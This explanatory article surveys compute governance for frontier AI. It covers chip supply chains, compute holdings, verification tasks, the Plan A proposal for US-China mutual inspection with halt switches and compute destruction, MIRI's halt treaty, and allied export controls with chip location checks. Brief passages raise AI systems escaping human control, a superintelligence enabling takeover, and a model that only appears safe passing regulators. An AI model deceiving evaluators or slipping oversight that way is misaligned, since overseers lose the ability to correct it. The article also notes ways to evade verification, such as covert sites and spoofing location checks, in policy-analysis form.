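# Compute governance and who would verify frontier AI development

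## Computing power, verification and who controls them now

Compute governance means setting or enforcing rules on artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centres that AI runs on. "Compute" is short for computing power. This approach matters most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because developers need very large amounts of compute to train and run them. A government or treaty body could therefore start with a developer's machines when checking whether the developer is following the rules, a process called verification.

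Whether verification can work is partly an engineering problem, but who should carry it out is a political question. Someone has to enter the building, read the measurements, decide whether a developer has broken a rule, and punish any violation. The candidates include the United States and China inspecting each other, the United States with its allies, an international inspectorate, and independent organisations. Some people would rather nobody built such a system.

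### What chips and data centres do

A frontier model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust little by little until the model performs well on its training examples. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, and AI chips are processors that do many of these calculations at once. The best-known AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers designed to draw images and AI researchers began using around 2010. A single chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *Topic Overview* (2026), an introduction to the hardware by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

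Developers wire thousands of these chips together in a data centre, a building with its own heavy power supply, cooling and fast internal network. Some of the chips run experiments, some train the next model, and some handle inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million average American homes. OpenAI split that compute about evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Even an exact count of a developer's chips therefore doesn't show how they are being used.

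### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Besides compute, an AI model needs data to learn from and algorithms, which are the methods and code that turn the data into a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the argument for governing AI through compute its standard form. Its nineteen authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a number of universities and institutes, and they credited a 2018 work by T. Hwang as a forerunner. The paper starts from the fact that people can easily copy and share data, algorithms and trained models, and that one person's use of a copy doesn't limit anyone else's. Chips, however, are physical objects, and a chip that is busy with one job is unavailable for another. The paper then names four properties that make compute governable.

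Compute is detectable because frontier work occupies thousands of chips in large buildings that draw a lot of power. It is excludable because an owner can lock a door or close an account, whereas nobody can recall a leaked file. It is also quantifiable. The amount of computation in a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the peak speed of each chip, times the fraction of that peak the chips reach, times the length of the run. An outsider can establish the number of chips and their peak speed fairly well but has to estimate the fraction. Finally, the supply chain for compute is concentrated, with a few firms dominating several of the key steps.

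Nvidia, AMD and Google design AI chips, and Broadcom produces Google's, which are called TPUs. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists the Dutch company ASML as the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. Almost all the computing power behind AI models flows through one foundry in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. TSMC also does the advanced packaging that joins processors to their high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* treats processors, packaging and memory as the three critical components. China's main alternative is Huawei, which Epoch AI estimates will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia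 in 2026.

Another reason to monitor computing hardware is that it is easier to check than the models themselves. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that even developers have trouble verifying many properties of their own models, because the science of interpreting a model's inner workings is not yet good enough. A second party, however, could check the quantity and location of compute now or fairly soon.

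The four properties hold less firmly in practice than on paper, and detectability has been tested the most. Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 in violation of US export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's stock and slightly more than the entire compute of SpaceXAI, one of the five largest frontier developers, at the same date. Some of this smuggling left traces in trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, for instance, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Such a gap indicates that chips were moved, but it cannot be used to locate them.

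Sastry and colleagues thought governments could use the four properties to see who is developing what, to steer compute towards beneficial uses, and to enforce prohibitions. Their examples include an international register of chips and a requirement that several parties consent before a risky training run. They disagreed a good deal about which of these ideas, if any, were desirable. They also listed ways compute governance could fail. Algorithms improve, so a given capability needs less compute each year, and some small specialised models are dangerous without needing much compute.

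"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" warns that naive or poorly scoped compute governance carries significant risks for privacy, for the economy and through the centralisation of power. It advises regulators to leave small-scale compute alone, to use compute controls only for risks that justify acting in advance, and to surround every control with substantive and procedural safeguards. The danger of centralised power is closely tied to the concentrated supply chain. A handful of suppliers is easy for a regulator to supervise, but whoever directs those suppliers also has power over everyone who needs a chip.

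### Who holds the compute

Shares of the world's AI compute depend on whether one counts chips by location, owner or user.

Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which gives estimates from October 2026 based on customs records. All other countries together have under a fifth. The American lead is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language news report on the same estimates, puts the US share of newly acquired compute at 78% for the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, according to the same report, but a much smaller share of computing power because it relies more on weaker chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's flagship sites, has an estimated 7% of the capacity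 of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had roughly a quarter, or around 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. These figures leave out smuggled chips and do not capture every owner. They also count chips by owner, not location, and American companies often build abroad, so the ownership figures should not be added to or subtracted from the country figures.

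The developers of frontier models are yet another group. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute each used in December 2025 and the main owners of the hardware, as described in its *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Compute used, median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Who mainly owns the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
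| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. If Google's 5 million was a quarter of the world total, the total was around 20 million, and the five leading developers were using slightly less than a third of it. This rough estimate agrees with Epoch AI's conclusion that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Much of the remainder ranks advertisements, recommends videos or serves cloud customers. An inspector looking for frontier training would have to distinguish it from this other work, which often runs on the same kinds of chip. An inspector interested in OpenAI or Anthropic would mostly have to visit data centers owned by other companies,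 since both rent nearly all the compute they use.

All of these numbers go out of date quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's whole fleet nine months earlier. At a steady 2.5-fold growth rate, about 60% of the world's compute is less than a year old at any given time. This helps a would-be verifier in one respect, because an agreement covering only chips made after it was signed would cover most of the stock within about a year if that growth continued.

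Existing computing power is harder to verify. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that Epoch AI's catalogue of very large data centres had more than sixty sites in July 2026, either running or under construction. Together they came to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of deployed AI compute. Most of the world's AI compute is therefore outside the catalogue. Its owners presumably know where it is, but a verifier would have to get the locations from them.

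### What verification must establish

The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines verification in general as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification of compute use into two tasks. The first is to confirm that what a developer or data centre reports doing with its compute (its declared uses) is true and within the rules. The verifier must check that models and outputs were produced as the developer reported, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. The second is to establish that there are no large undeclared uses, where "large" means thousands of chips running for months, so a university laboratory would not count. The verifier must account for all the working time of known data centres, and rule out hidden data centres and big scattered collections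 of chips. Both tasks are necessary, because a developer that truthfully reported nine training runs and concealed a tenth would pass every test on the nine. Together they show only whether the parties kept the rules, and Baker and colleagues note that whether the rules make anyone safer is a separate question. The methods they survey range from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes, and many of the technical ones do not exist yet.

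### The five parts of verification power

A cloud company owns a hypothetical data centre with 100,000 chips, and an AI developer rents all of it. Over 90 days, the site has 9 million chip-days to account for, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. The developer declares 6 million chip-days for training a new model and 2 million for serving customers. That leaves 1 million undeclared, equivalent to about 11,000 chips running for the whole period. To investigate that gap, somebody needs power over the site, and that power has five parts.

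Access is the ability to get into a site. Ideally it is backed by an inspection right, which is a recognised entitlement to enter the site, read its records or attach instruments to it. An inspector with access can count the chips in person on a day she chooses.

Instruments are the devices and software that do the measuring, and whoever designs, installs and maintains them controls them. A cloud company will wonder whether power meters brought by inspectors also record other information, and the inspectors will wonder whether meters supplied by the company miss something.

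Control over data means deciding who receives the readings, how detailed they are, and whom the recipients may tell. A rival could learn how the developer builds its models from a full log of the training run, but it would learn very little from a total of chip-days.

Judgement is the authority to decide what the evidence means. If a million chip-days are unaccounted for, someone has to decide whether the chips were idle or under repair, or whether the developer used them for an undisclosed training run.

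Sanction is the authority to impose a consequence. Whoever holds it might fine the cloud company, cut off its supply of new chips, or use a halt switch, which lets an outside party stop AI chips from working.

Verification power is the combined control of access, meters, data, judgment and sanctions, and different parties can control each part. At the imagined site, an international body could have access, two rival governments could build the meters together, a sealed computer could release only totals, a panel of experts could judge, and the host government could keep the sanction for itself. Existing proposals divide the parts in various ways. In one model that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would check that notice before providing the machines. The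 government or international body would receive data without entering a building, and the cloud company, which controls access anyway, could impose a modest sanction by refusing service. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring multiple parties to approve any enforcement action, which would divide control of the sanction. Epoch AI has a fair amount of data, all of it from public sources and estimates, but controls none of the other four parts.

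Some divisions are less stable than they look. A party that can impose sanctions but has no data must rely on what others tell it before it acts. A party with data can still publish without formal authority to judge, and may do considerable damage by doing so. Technology can also combine functions that a treaty tried to keep separate. For example, a meter built into a chip that can also switch the chip off is both a measuring instrument and a sanction. Baker and colleagues urge particular caution about such dual-purpose mechanisms, and warn more broadly that verification without adequate restraint could centralise both information and power.

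Entrenchment is a lasting advantage that its holders keep partly because of rules, not only because of their own performance. Google's quarter of the world's compute is not entrenchment if Google just built faster than its competitors. But if governments agreed on a compute ceiling (an upper limit on the compute a developer or country may use for a stated purpose) and set each party's limit at its present level, Google's lead would depend partly on the agreement. A competitor could no longer close the gap by building faster. A rough test is whether the advantage would last if the rule were removed.

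Recourse is a way for a party harmed by a decision, or shut out of it, to have the decision reviewed or reversed, or to receive compensation. If inspectors mistook idle time for a secret training run and halted the hypothetical data centre, its owner would want a hearing, a restart and probably payment for the lost weeks. The owner would at least have taken part in the process. A hospital in another country that depended on the developer's model would lose its service the same day, even though no inspector had visited it and its government had no say in the rules. Holding some of the five parts does not guarantee recourse, and a party that holds none could still have it, for example if the agreement gave the hospital somewhere to complain.

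## The case for mutual inspection by the United States and China

Either the United States or China could wreck any agreement on frontier AI by ignoring it. Together they have most of the world's AI compute, and no outside body could force either government to stop a training run it considered vital. If one secretly raced ahead, the other would have strong reasons to follow, and other countries' compliance would hardly matter. So each has to be confident that the other is complying. The most direct way to get that confidence is for each to inspect the other, and a government whose security depends on the findings will probably trust its own inspectors and instruments more than anyone else's.

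The two governments could inspect each other's AI development without liking each other. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes AI forecasts, draws a comparison with the Second World War in 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). American and Soviet staffs coordinated constantly against Germany while Soviet agents spied on the atomic bomb project. Two governments can also settle terms faster than fifty, and speed matters because the world's stock of AI chips is more than doubling every year. Other countries could join once the two had a working system, though they would have to join fairly soon because key steps in making advanced chips depend on the Netherlands and Taiwan.

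Kokotajlo and five co-authors worked this idea out in detail in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026). Their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power after a race to superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at practically everything. In Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo and his co-authors think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

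Plan A is a recommendation in the form of a story. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a launch post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that in the story America makes only good choices, while everybody else behaves as they naturally would. The post puts the chance of governments doing something like it at between 5% and 20%. Even if they did, Kokotajlo would expect roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, but he considers every alternative he knows of worse.

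### Why either country would agree

Kokotajlo gives three reasons for a government to want the deal and thinks any one of them could be enough. First, nobody can reliably control AI systems now, and control will get harder as they improve. Second, whoever controlled the first superintelligence could become a dictator, which ought to frighten every other official, soldier and citizen. Third, a country that saw itself falling permanently behind might go to war to prevent it.

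China's interest in a deal is doubtful in the short run. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side, in which case they have no use for a deal. He expects them to reconsider if they conclude that America's lead in compute will keep them behind. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critical essay, doubts that a rising power would accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid a defeat it doesn't foresee. It puts the American lead in model quality at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, because the party falling behind generally does. That is plausible, but it also means the two countries may never want a deal at the same time.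 Kokotajlo guesses, without much confidence, that the United States would be the less willing of the two because it is ahead.

Under these terms, the United States would give up its lead in algorithms, since developers would have to publish how they train their models. In exchange, China would accept an American advantage in compute, which the deal would lock in to some extent. Kokotajlo thinks negotiators should settle the exact balance.

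### Tracking chips and watching data centres

Under Plan A, tracking begins at the factories that make AI chips, which register with their government and submit to inspections, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten essay that defends the plan. Buyers such as Google do the same, and need further permission to resell the chips. Data centres that house the chips also register, and pass inspection only if they are very secure against cyber-attack. The essay compares these rules to American rules for addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and be inspected. Its guess is that the rules would add a few per cent to the price of a chip.

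The registers are meant to let each government account for its own chips and then show them to the other. Smuggling could prevent this even if both sides were sincere. Kokotajlo imagines Chinese officials admitting that they can't find some of their chips and American officials refusing to believe them. He therefore thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

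The two countries then publicly declare their AI compute and let each other inspect the sites. Kokotajlo says about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres owned by big companies, and that the remaining 1%, an estimate from Plan A's compute supplement, is too little to matter much. That may be optimistic for China, because Epoch AI estimates that chips smuggled there make up about 3% of the world's stock. The two figures measure different things, since many smuggled chips may be in large buildings that Beijing could declare if it knew about them.

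Inspectors' visits are not enough on their own, so the plan also puts monitoring hardware in the data centres, including optical taps that let an outside party see what the chips are computing. The initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Whether such devices can monitor the chips without exposing secrets is a separate engineering problem.

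Plan A treats data centres differently depending on what they do. Those that serve customers would operate much as they do today, with some privacy for users. Those that train models would publish their activity logs, so anyone could see a new model's architecture, the training methods and the techniques meant to make it safe. Plan A calls this total research transparency. The trained model's weights would stay secret, because anyone with a copy could remove the model's safeguards.

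Much of the verification comes from the publishing requirement. Kokotajlo contrasts it with a system in which government auditors visit once a month. Developers could do as they liked between visits, and a few auditors might fail to recognise a dangerous experiment presented as harmless safety research. If the logs appear online as the work happens, rival companies and foreign governments can also read them, and they have strong motives to look for problems. *total research transparency would be nice* (2026), a commentary that describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal, adds that people could learn which practices are frightening and stop them.

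### The power to destroy each other's compute

Plan A's last resort, if the deal breaks down, is mutually assured compute destruction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) had earlier described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime resembling nuclear mutual assured destruction, in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for unilateral dominance in AI. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a survey of responses, classes Plan A's mechanism as a version of MAIM. Plan A differs in calling for both countries to agree to their vulnerability in advance and build it into their hardware.

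Compute keeps growing while a deal to slow AI development holds. Suppose that in 2029 a developer is one year away from superintelligence and agrees to hold back. By 2033 there are far more chips, and if the deal then collapses, the same developer might need only a month. A slowdown that ended this way could leave everyone worse off than if nobody had signed. Plan A proposes that all compute built after the deal should be easy for the other side to destroy, because destroying it would return both countries to roughly their position in 2029.

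One way to do this is a halt switch. American chips would stop working without a regular code from China, and Chinese chips would stop without one from the United States. The technology may not be ready in time, in which case the plan would begin with cruder switches. The other way is for each country to build its new data centres close to the other. The United States would put its own in a country such as Mongolia, and China would put its own in a country such as Canada. In a crisis, each could seize the other's sites without firing missiles at the other's territory, and the staff would presumably destroy the chips first. Some politicians distrust a technical mechanism that someone might hack, and others can't imagine building national data centres abroad, so the proposal is to do both.

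The deterrent has a weakness that nuclear deterrence lacks. A country under nuclear attack has little left to lose by retaliating, whereas a country that destroys its rival's compute can expect to lose its own and much of its economy with it. Either country might cheat on the assumption that the other would not accept those losses. Kokotajlo accepts that the losses would be enormous and says he wants them to be, so that neither country uses the deterrent over a tariff. In his view, a breach that isn't alarming enough to justify such losses calls for ordinary diplomacy. He concedes that a country with a persuasive but mistaken safety argument might go ahead, betting that the other would not carry out its threat.

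Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) examines what happens if nobody presses the button. The dry tinder is the compute that accumulates under the deal. If a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented a sudden leap in AI capability, the extra chips could cause the leap the deal was meant to prevent. This matters more to someone who puts the risk of extinction from an uncontrolled race at 10% than to someone who puts it at 99%, since a faster race can't make 99% much worse. Tom Davidson, who has pressed this point, proposes the reverse arrangement, which would freeze new compute and let software progress continue. Kokotajlo calls that a reasonable alternative, but he prefers Plan A because governments can destroy data centres but can't uninvent an algorithm, and because some safety methods may need ten times as much compute.

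A country could also leave its declared sites alone and build a hidden one. The team considered a case in which China assembles smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station, and estimated how much power the project would need and how quickly its AI would improve. They concluded that a project of this size couldn't keep up with the open ones for at least the first few years. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks 100,000 hidden chips could produce superintelligence in two years should expect today's giant data centres to do it in months, and should be even more frightened of having no deal. However, *additional research for plan a* (2026), a list of open questions, says the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

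Plan A divides verification power in an unusual way. The rival government gets access and instruments, and the public gets the training data, but each country would judge and regulate its own companies. The rival also holds the heaviest sanction, which is the loss of a country's new data centres. Diplomacy is the only step between a domestic regulator's decision and that sanction.

### How Plan A means to spread power

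Proponents of mutual inspection want many companies in several countries to have AI of about the same quality, so that nobody can dominate the rest. Letting the United States and China shut down each other's AI industries seems an odd way to disperse power, but proponents argue that the alternative is worse because one to three companies, or one government, would have the only superintelligence in the world.

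Every company would work under the same compute ceiling, which the participating governments would gradually raise. Since developers would have to publish their research, a company elsewhere with the same amount of compute could build a comparable model. Middle powers, meaning countries much weaker than the United States or China, would receive a share of compute as a condition of joining. Some would gain more direct leverage by hosting data centres. Mongolia, for example, has no AI industry, but if it hosted American data centres, it would physically control the site and could demand to see what they were being used for or to own part of them. Within a year or two of the deal, most major countries would belong to what the scenario calls the Consortium.

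Plan A forecasts that in 2035 about ten companies, spread over three to six countries, will have at least 25% as much compute as the leading developer. All five of the largest developers already met that threshold in December 2025, when the smallest of them, SpaceXAI, was using about 35% as much compute as OpenAI. Plan A would therefore at most double the number of companies near the front. The bigger change would be in where they are, since those five are all American.

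Kokotajlo claims only that power would be less concentrated than under the other plans his team considered, not that it would be less concentrated than it is today. Each country's share is also vague, and he says the team "handwaved" over the negotiations that would settle it.

### A halt led by the same two countries

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, also proposes that the United States and China take the lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes how their coalition would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit dangerous research. The training limits are set in FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations a computer performs, and are meant to stay fixed, whereas Plan A's ceiling rises each year. The coalition would enforce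 the limits by tracking chips and checking how their owners use them. People could keep using current AI, but developers could not make it more capable, possibly for decades.

The two plans also differ on who inspects. MIRI's draft treaty gives the job to a new international agency and cites the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, under which countries may keep nuclear facilities if inspectors can confirm peaceful use. The agency would monitor clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, a far lower threshold than Plan A's, which covers large data centres. It could use less intrusive methods at military or intelligence sites, although other members might resent this, especially if they had little say in the decision. No voting formula could make the other members equal to the two leaders in practice, because the coalition would collapse if either leader left.

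MIRI's draft would let factories keep making chips, so it too would leave chips that a cheater could use to build superintelligence. MIRI considered destroying existing chips so that a cheater would need more time, but decided that the benefit didn't clearly outweigh the drawbacks as long as inspectors could track the chips instead.

Kokotajlo is sympathetic to a halt and might support one if it proved easier to sustain. He mainly fears that a new president would abandon it before the technical problems were solved. He says people at MIRI worry that under Plan A, officials under pressure to allow progress will approve an AI system that only appears safe. He more or less agrees, since his own greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous.

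### The missing decision procedure

That worry leads to the most serious gap in the plan. In the scenario, a dispute begins in 2031 when a Chinese company finds a promising and potentially lucrative way for AI systems to keep learning on the job. Safety checks at that point depend on testing a model before its release, and a model that keeps learning will no longer be the one that passed. Everyone quickly finds out about the research from the published logs. Chinese regulators are content with it, but American regulators want a ban. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout, and Xi Jinping finally agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, governments in the scenario ban practices that a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe.

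*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is only half an agreement. Treaties and constitutions are supposed to narrow what the parties can fight about and give them a procedure for settling the rest. Plan A has elaborate rules for monitoring and destroying compute but none for how countries would decide which uses to allow. The essay asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". It also suggests that this gap may be deliberate. Two members who disagree cannot settle the matter by majority vote, and if other countries voted, one of them could hold the deciding vote, which neither Washington nor Beijing would want.

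The Plan A author who answered him said the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well, but would gladly adopt a better international procedure if someone devised one. Even the loose version, with open research and mutual destruction but everything else decided case by case, would be a significant improvement on the present.

The critic replied that he worried about whether anyone would sign. A leader who signed Plan A would exchange a diffuse danger from AI for the definite danger that a rival could cripple the national economy. The rival might use that ability for reasons unrelated to AI, for instance because its own economy depended less on chips. A dangerous AI project would also set off no clear alarm. Radar can detect missiles in the air, but the evidence of such a project would be testimony from a panel of experts who disagree.

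The reply is a fair defence of Plan A against having no deal at all. But it doesn't address the point about signing, and I don't think vagueness would help much there, because the more power a treaty gives a rival, the more a government will want to know when the rival may use it. Kokotajlo's argument that the high cost of destruction confines it to extreme cases is a partial answer, since it explains why neither side would use the switch lightly but not how they would settle the many less serious disputes.

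### Keeping the controls and dropping the rest

If the United States and China did sign a deal, they might still adopt the parts of Plan A that strengthen governments and leave out the parts that spread power. The Astral Codex Ten essay supports the plan but gives this risk as one reason for being less optimistic than the Plan A team. For example, a government could ban new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but never require companies to publish their methods. A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argued more generally that every plan for handling AI safely without concentrating power has an otherwise identical version that favours whoever carries it out, and that those same people choose which version to follow.

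Plan A concedes that the United States and China could begin with the plan and slide into a more authoritarian version. It argues that every other proposal on offer carries the same risk, and that Plan A at least puts frontier AI in more companies and countries and lets the public see more of what they do. It also accepts that the plan would still work reasonably well without the open-weight ban and with stronger privacy for users.

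If Washington and Beijing showed their training logs only to each other, they would lose the outside experts and rival companies who might catch what government inspectors missed. Each therefore has a selfish reason to keep publishing the logs, though it may not be strong enough, given how much both governments value secrecy. Compute for middle powers would be easier to drop. The Netherlands, Taiwan and any country hosting the data centres could bargain for a share because the two powers need something from them, but a country with no chips, no factories and no useful location would depend on goodwill.

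### What the two governments have agreed

Talks between the two governments are far from mutual inspection. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), China announced a government dialogue on AI as a formal outcome of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing, but Washington at first issued no matching statement. The American announcement came after another summit in September. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the two countries would hold a dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents.

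The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and the Chinese account said that AI should always remain under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026). The two governments announced no inspection rights, chip register or compute ceiling after either meeting.

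A more modest proposal fits this stage better than Plan A does. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, examines how the two countries could turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that someone can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and ways for both countries to develop verification methods that each can trust. Some of the methods are much less mature than others, and the paper calls for more research and testing, along with contact with officials and industry, before anyone settles on an arrangement. IFP, an American think tank, similarly recommends that the US government use the bilateral dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare verification measures.

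Kokotajlo now thinks Plan A gave too much weight to getting China's agreement first. He would start with American rules, such as a requirement that frontier developers use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, which now take up perhaps half. Officials could check the split without knowing much about the work. He guesses that this requirement would slow AI progress by 25% to 50%, and that China would slow down too, because so much of its progress builds on American ideas. The United States would then invite China to match the rules, and mutual inspection would begin at that point.

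## The case for control by the United States and its allies

The United States can regulate its own developers without China's agreement, and it could run a larger system with friendly governments on the same basis. The companies that make the hardest parts of an advanced AI chip are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If those five agreed on terms of sale, any other country would have to accept them, smuggle chips or spend years building its own industry. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that this supply chain is easier to guard than the nuclear one. Each of the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have between one and three.

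The allies could also punish a violation without a rival's consent, by refusing to sell it more chips. Chips become outdated within a few years, so even if a government stockpiled them before breaking the rules, its developers would gradually fall behind. This threat is more believable than destroying a rival's data centres because it is much milder.

The other argument for allied control is about trust. An inspectorate with Chinese members would bring Chinese officials into American data centres, or at least show them readings from inside. Belfield gives espionage as one reason why a body of American allies without China is more likely. The United States already shares military secrets with NATO members, and even more sensitive intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Supporters of allied control need only believe that several elected governments, though fallible, are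 less likely to abuse the system than a group that includes China.

The case assumes that frontier AI will keep needing huge quantities of new chips. Belfield accepts that it would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient algorithms or learned to train large models on scattered hardware.

### How an export licence becomes a check

An export control forbids companies from sending certain goods abroad without a licence. It becomes a form of verification when the licence depends on how the buyer will use the goods, because the seller has to collect evidence about the buyer and give it to the government.

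The American rule of 15 January 2026 on selling AI chips to China covers chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Officials used to presume they would refuse such sales, but now they consider each application on its merits if the exporter certifies a long list of facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the branch of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the rule as *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

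The exporter must describe the physical security of the Chinese site and how the buyer screens its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing power over the internet, the exporter must also list any intended remote users who are based, or whose parent company is based, in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba, North Korea or Venezuela. Military and intelligence users may not use the chips, even remotely. The licence also covers the models a Chinese company trains on the chips, since the buyer may not pass on their weights to anyone the application didn't name unless the Bureau agrees.

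An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter has said. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal. It may test only a sample of the chips.

Other conditions protect American customers. A company may export to China and Macau no more than half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States, so a company that had shipped a million H200s at home could export at most 500,000. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau announcement that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

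The rule is much better at verifying who has the chips than what they do with them. The laboratory's work ends before the chips leave the country. After that, the Bureau depends largely on documents from the buyer. It says it will routinely confirm the exporter's certifications by any methods it thinks appropriate, but the rule creates no right to enter a Chinese data centre and doesn't require anyone to report the size of a training run. In the earlier example of a site with a million undeclared chip-days, officials would learn from these documents who was renting the chips, but not what the chips were used for during those chip-days.

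The rule also gives broad discretion to the Bureau, which may disqualify a testing laboratory "at any time and for any reason". Any exporter using that laboratory then loses the easier review until it finds another. The rule took effect on the day of publication without public comment, which export-control law permits.

### Chips that prove their location

A chip might be able to show that it is still where the buyer said it would be, which documents can't do. In the best-developed method, a server sends the chip a puzzle that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away, allowing for the round trip. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

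Moving a chip from Europe to China would add tens of milliseconds of delay, rather than the few microseconds Belfield gives, which makes the test easier than he suggests. But anyone who extracted the chip's key could answer from Europe while the chip ran in China, so the method also needs tamper-resistant hardware.

The January rule still doesn't require location checks or any other reporting from chips after export. Belfield's plan introduces location checks in the third of four stages because, when he wrote in 2024, engineers had only begun to develop the hardware. In the first stage, each top-end chip would get a unique number, and companies would report every transfer to a register. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start the register. In the second stage, the last recorded holder of a missing chip would be responsible for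 it, and inspectors would carry out random audits.

Random audits can detect large diversions by checking fairly few chips. If a company has diverted 5% of its chips, an inspector who asks to see 60 at random has about a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. She would need to check far more to catch a company that had diverted one chip in a thousand, but such small diversions matter less because frontier training takes thousands of chips.

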